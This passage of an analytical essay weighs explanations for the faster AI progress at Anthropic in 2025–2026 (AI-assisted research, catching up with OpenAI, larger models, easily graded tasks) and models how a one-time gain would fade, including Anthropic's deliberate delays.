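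Nathan Lambert argues in *Lossy self-improvement* that friction keeps self-improvement from becoming explosive, which fits the evidence from 2026 better than either extreme. If Cotra is roughly right, Anthropic's researchers get about ten times as much done but its models improve only twice as fast, so most of the gain is lost to friction. The trend on the AECI may well look linear in hindsight, as Lambert predicted, but a straight line on that index means exponential growth in effective compute, and the line is now nearly twice as steep as before.

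### Other explanations for the faster progress

Anthropic may just have been catching up with OpenAI. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that the industry's acceleration in 2024 came from OpenAI, which introduced reasoning models first. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their rate of improvement roughly doubled as well. On this account, each company sped up once, for the same reason, and Anthropic did so a year later. Nobody credited coding agents with the change at OpenAI, because the agents of 2024 were not good enough.

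Kaplan's figures give this explanation some support. OpenAI gained 22 points in the 11 months between GPT-4o and o3, or about 24 points a year, not far below Anthropic's 29. METR's finding about training compute does not rule out the explanation, because reinforcement learning started from such a small share of training compute that a company could increase reinforcement learning many times over without much effect on the total.

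But Anthropic was already improving its models after pretraining well before late 2025. Claude 3.5 to 3.7 Sonnet gained 10 points in eight months with almost no change in loss. That pace, 15 points a year, matches Anthropic's overall trend before the acceleration. Catching up with OpenAI also should not have moved the frontier faster than OpenAI was already moving it, so the ratio for all developers should be close to 1. METR's figure is 1.4, which is lower than the 1.9 for Anthropic alone but still above 1. Catching up could therefore explain part of the acceleration, perhaps half, and most plausibly the part in late 2025 that METR attributed to causes other than AI.

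A second possibility is that Anthropic started building larger models. Mythos, which it began using internally in early 2026, belongs to a new line above Opus, previously its largest. When dprkay replotted METR's data, a sudden jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fit well. A jump without a steeper slope did not fit, because the unreleased models after Mythos improved too quickly. A company can move to a larger model only occasionally, so whatever part of the acceleration this explains will not continue by itself.

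METR warns that the AECI could also exaggerate the acceleration because it mostly covers work that a program can check. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, from June to October 2026, the length of research tasks that OpenAI's models reliably complete inside the company grew much more slowly than METR's benchmark trend would predict. His data come from OpenAI and Google and include little from Anthropic.

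If a focus on easily graded tasks inflated both growth rates equally, it did not change their ratio. It would create a false acceleration only if Anthropic focused on these tasks more after October 2025 than before. That is plausible, since developers were expanding reinforcement learning on them throughout the period. METR noted that the AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects, which is an error in the opposite direction. It was also concerned that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary pace look fast.

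The explanation most relevant to the slowdown claim is that AI did cause the acceleration, but only as a one-time gain from coding tools. This would be like the growth spurt that Cunningham and colleagues describe, except that the gain would be in researchers' time instead of computation. If coding used to take half of researchers' time, the tools could at most double their output. However, the gains that staff reported tripled between March and October, long after Claude had taken over most of the coding. Those polls are weak evidence of the size of the gains, but the threefold rise at least suggests that the gains were still growing.

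### How a slowdown would appear in the data

After a one-time gain, the easier ideas run out sooner and the pace drifts back towards what the growth in staff and chips can support. The table uses the growth equation for research to estimate roughly how long this takes. It assumes a single improvement doubles the pace of software progress, and it uses Ho and Whitfill's growth rates for OpenAI's research input and software efficiency. The exponent λ again measures how strongly extra research input raises the pace.

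| Time since the gain | Pace if λ = 1 | Pace if λ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 times the old pace | 2.0 times the old pace |
| 6 months | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 12 months | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 24 months | 1.1 | 1.1 |

In this calculation, software ends up 7 to 12 months ahead of where it would otherwise have been and stays ahead. On a chart of AECI scores, the line would steepen, then gradually become parallel to the old trend at a higher level. Scores would keep rising throughout, so new models would still set records.

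METR saw signs that some growth rates had recently risen further. This is evidence against a single gain in late 2025 explaining all of Anthropic's faster progress, because most of that gain's effect should have faded by October 2026. A series of gains could still explain it, such as better coding agents, then a larger model, then better agents again. Each gain would hide the fading effect of the previous one, and progress would slow only when the series ended.

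In a self-sustaining acceleration, by contrast, the slope would keep rising, from 29 points a year to 40 or 50. Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. A steady 29 points a year would be an intermediate case. If AI labour kept growing quickly, a constant slope would mean that ideas were getting harder to find about fast enough to offset the extra labour.

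It will take time to tell whether progress is following the new trend or the old one. After six months, a model on the new trend would be only about 7 points ahead, and individual scores can be wrong by several points. An average over the whole period since October 2025 would also hide a recent slowdown, because the fast early months would keep it high. The change between the latest few models is more informative, even though it is noisier.

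A slowdown could have several causes. A shortage of experiments would be the likely cause if companies with more chips per researcher slowed down less, while a shortage of ideas would be more likely if extra chips made no difference. *METR Time Horizons*, a forecast from early 2026, predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027 because reinforcement learning would by then take up a sizeable part of compute spending and could no longer grow so fast. Anthropic's results up to October showed no sign of such a slowdown.

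Anthropic has also begun to slow down deliberately. According to techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. It will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research to make later models more capable. In a series this short, a gap of six weeks or more between models could look like diminishing returns. The same article points out that only Anthropic's own documents record the original date and the delay, so an outsider who saw slower progress in 2027 would have trouble telling whether Anthropic lacked ideas or had chosen to wait.
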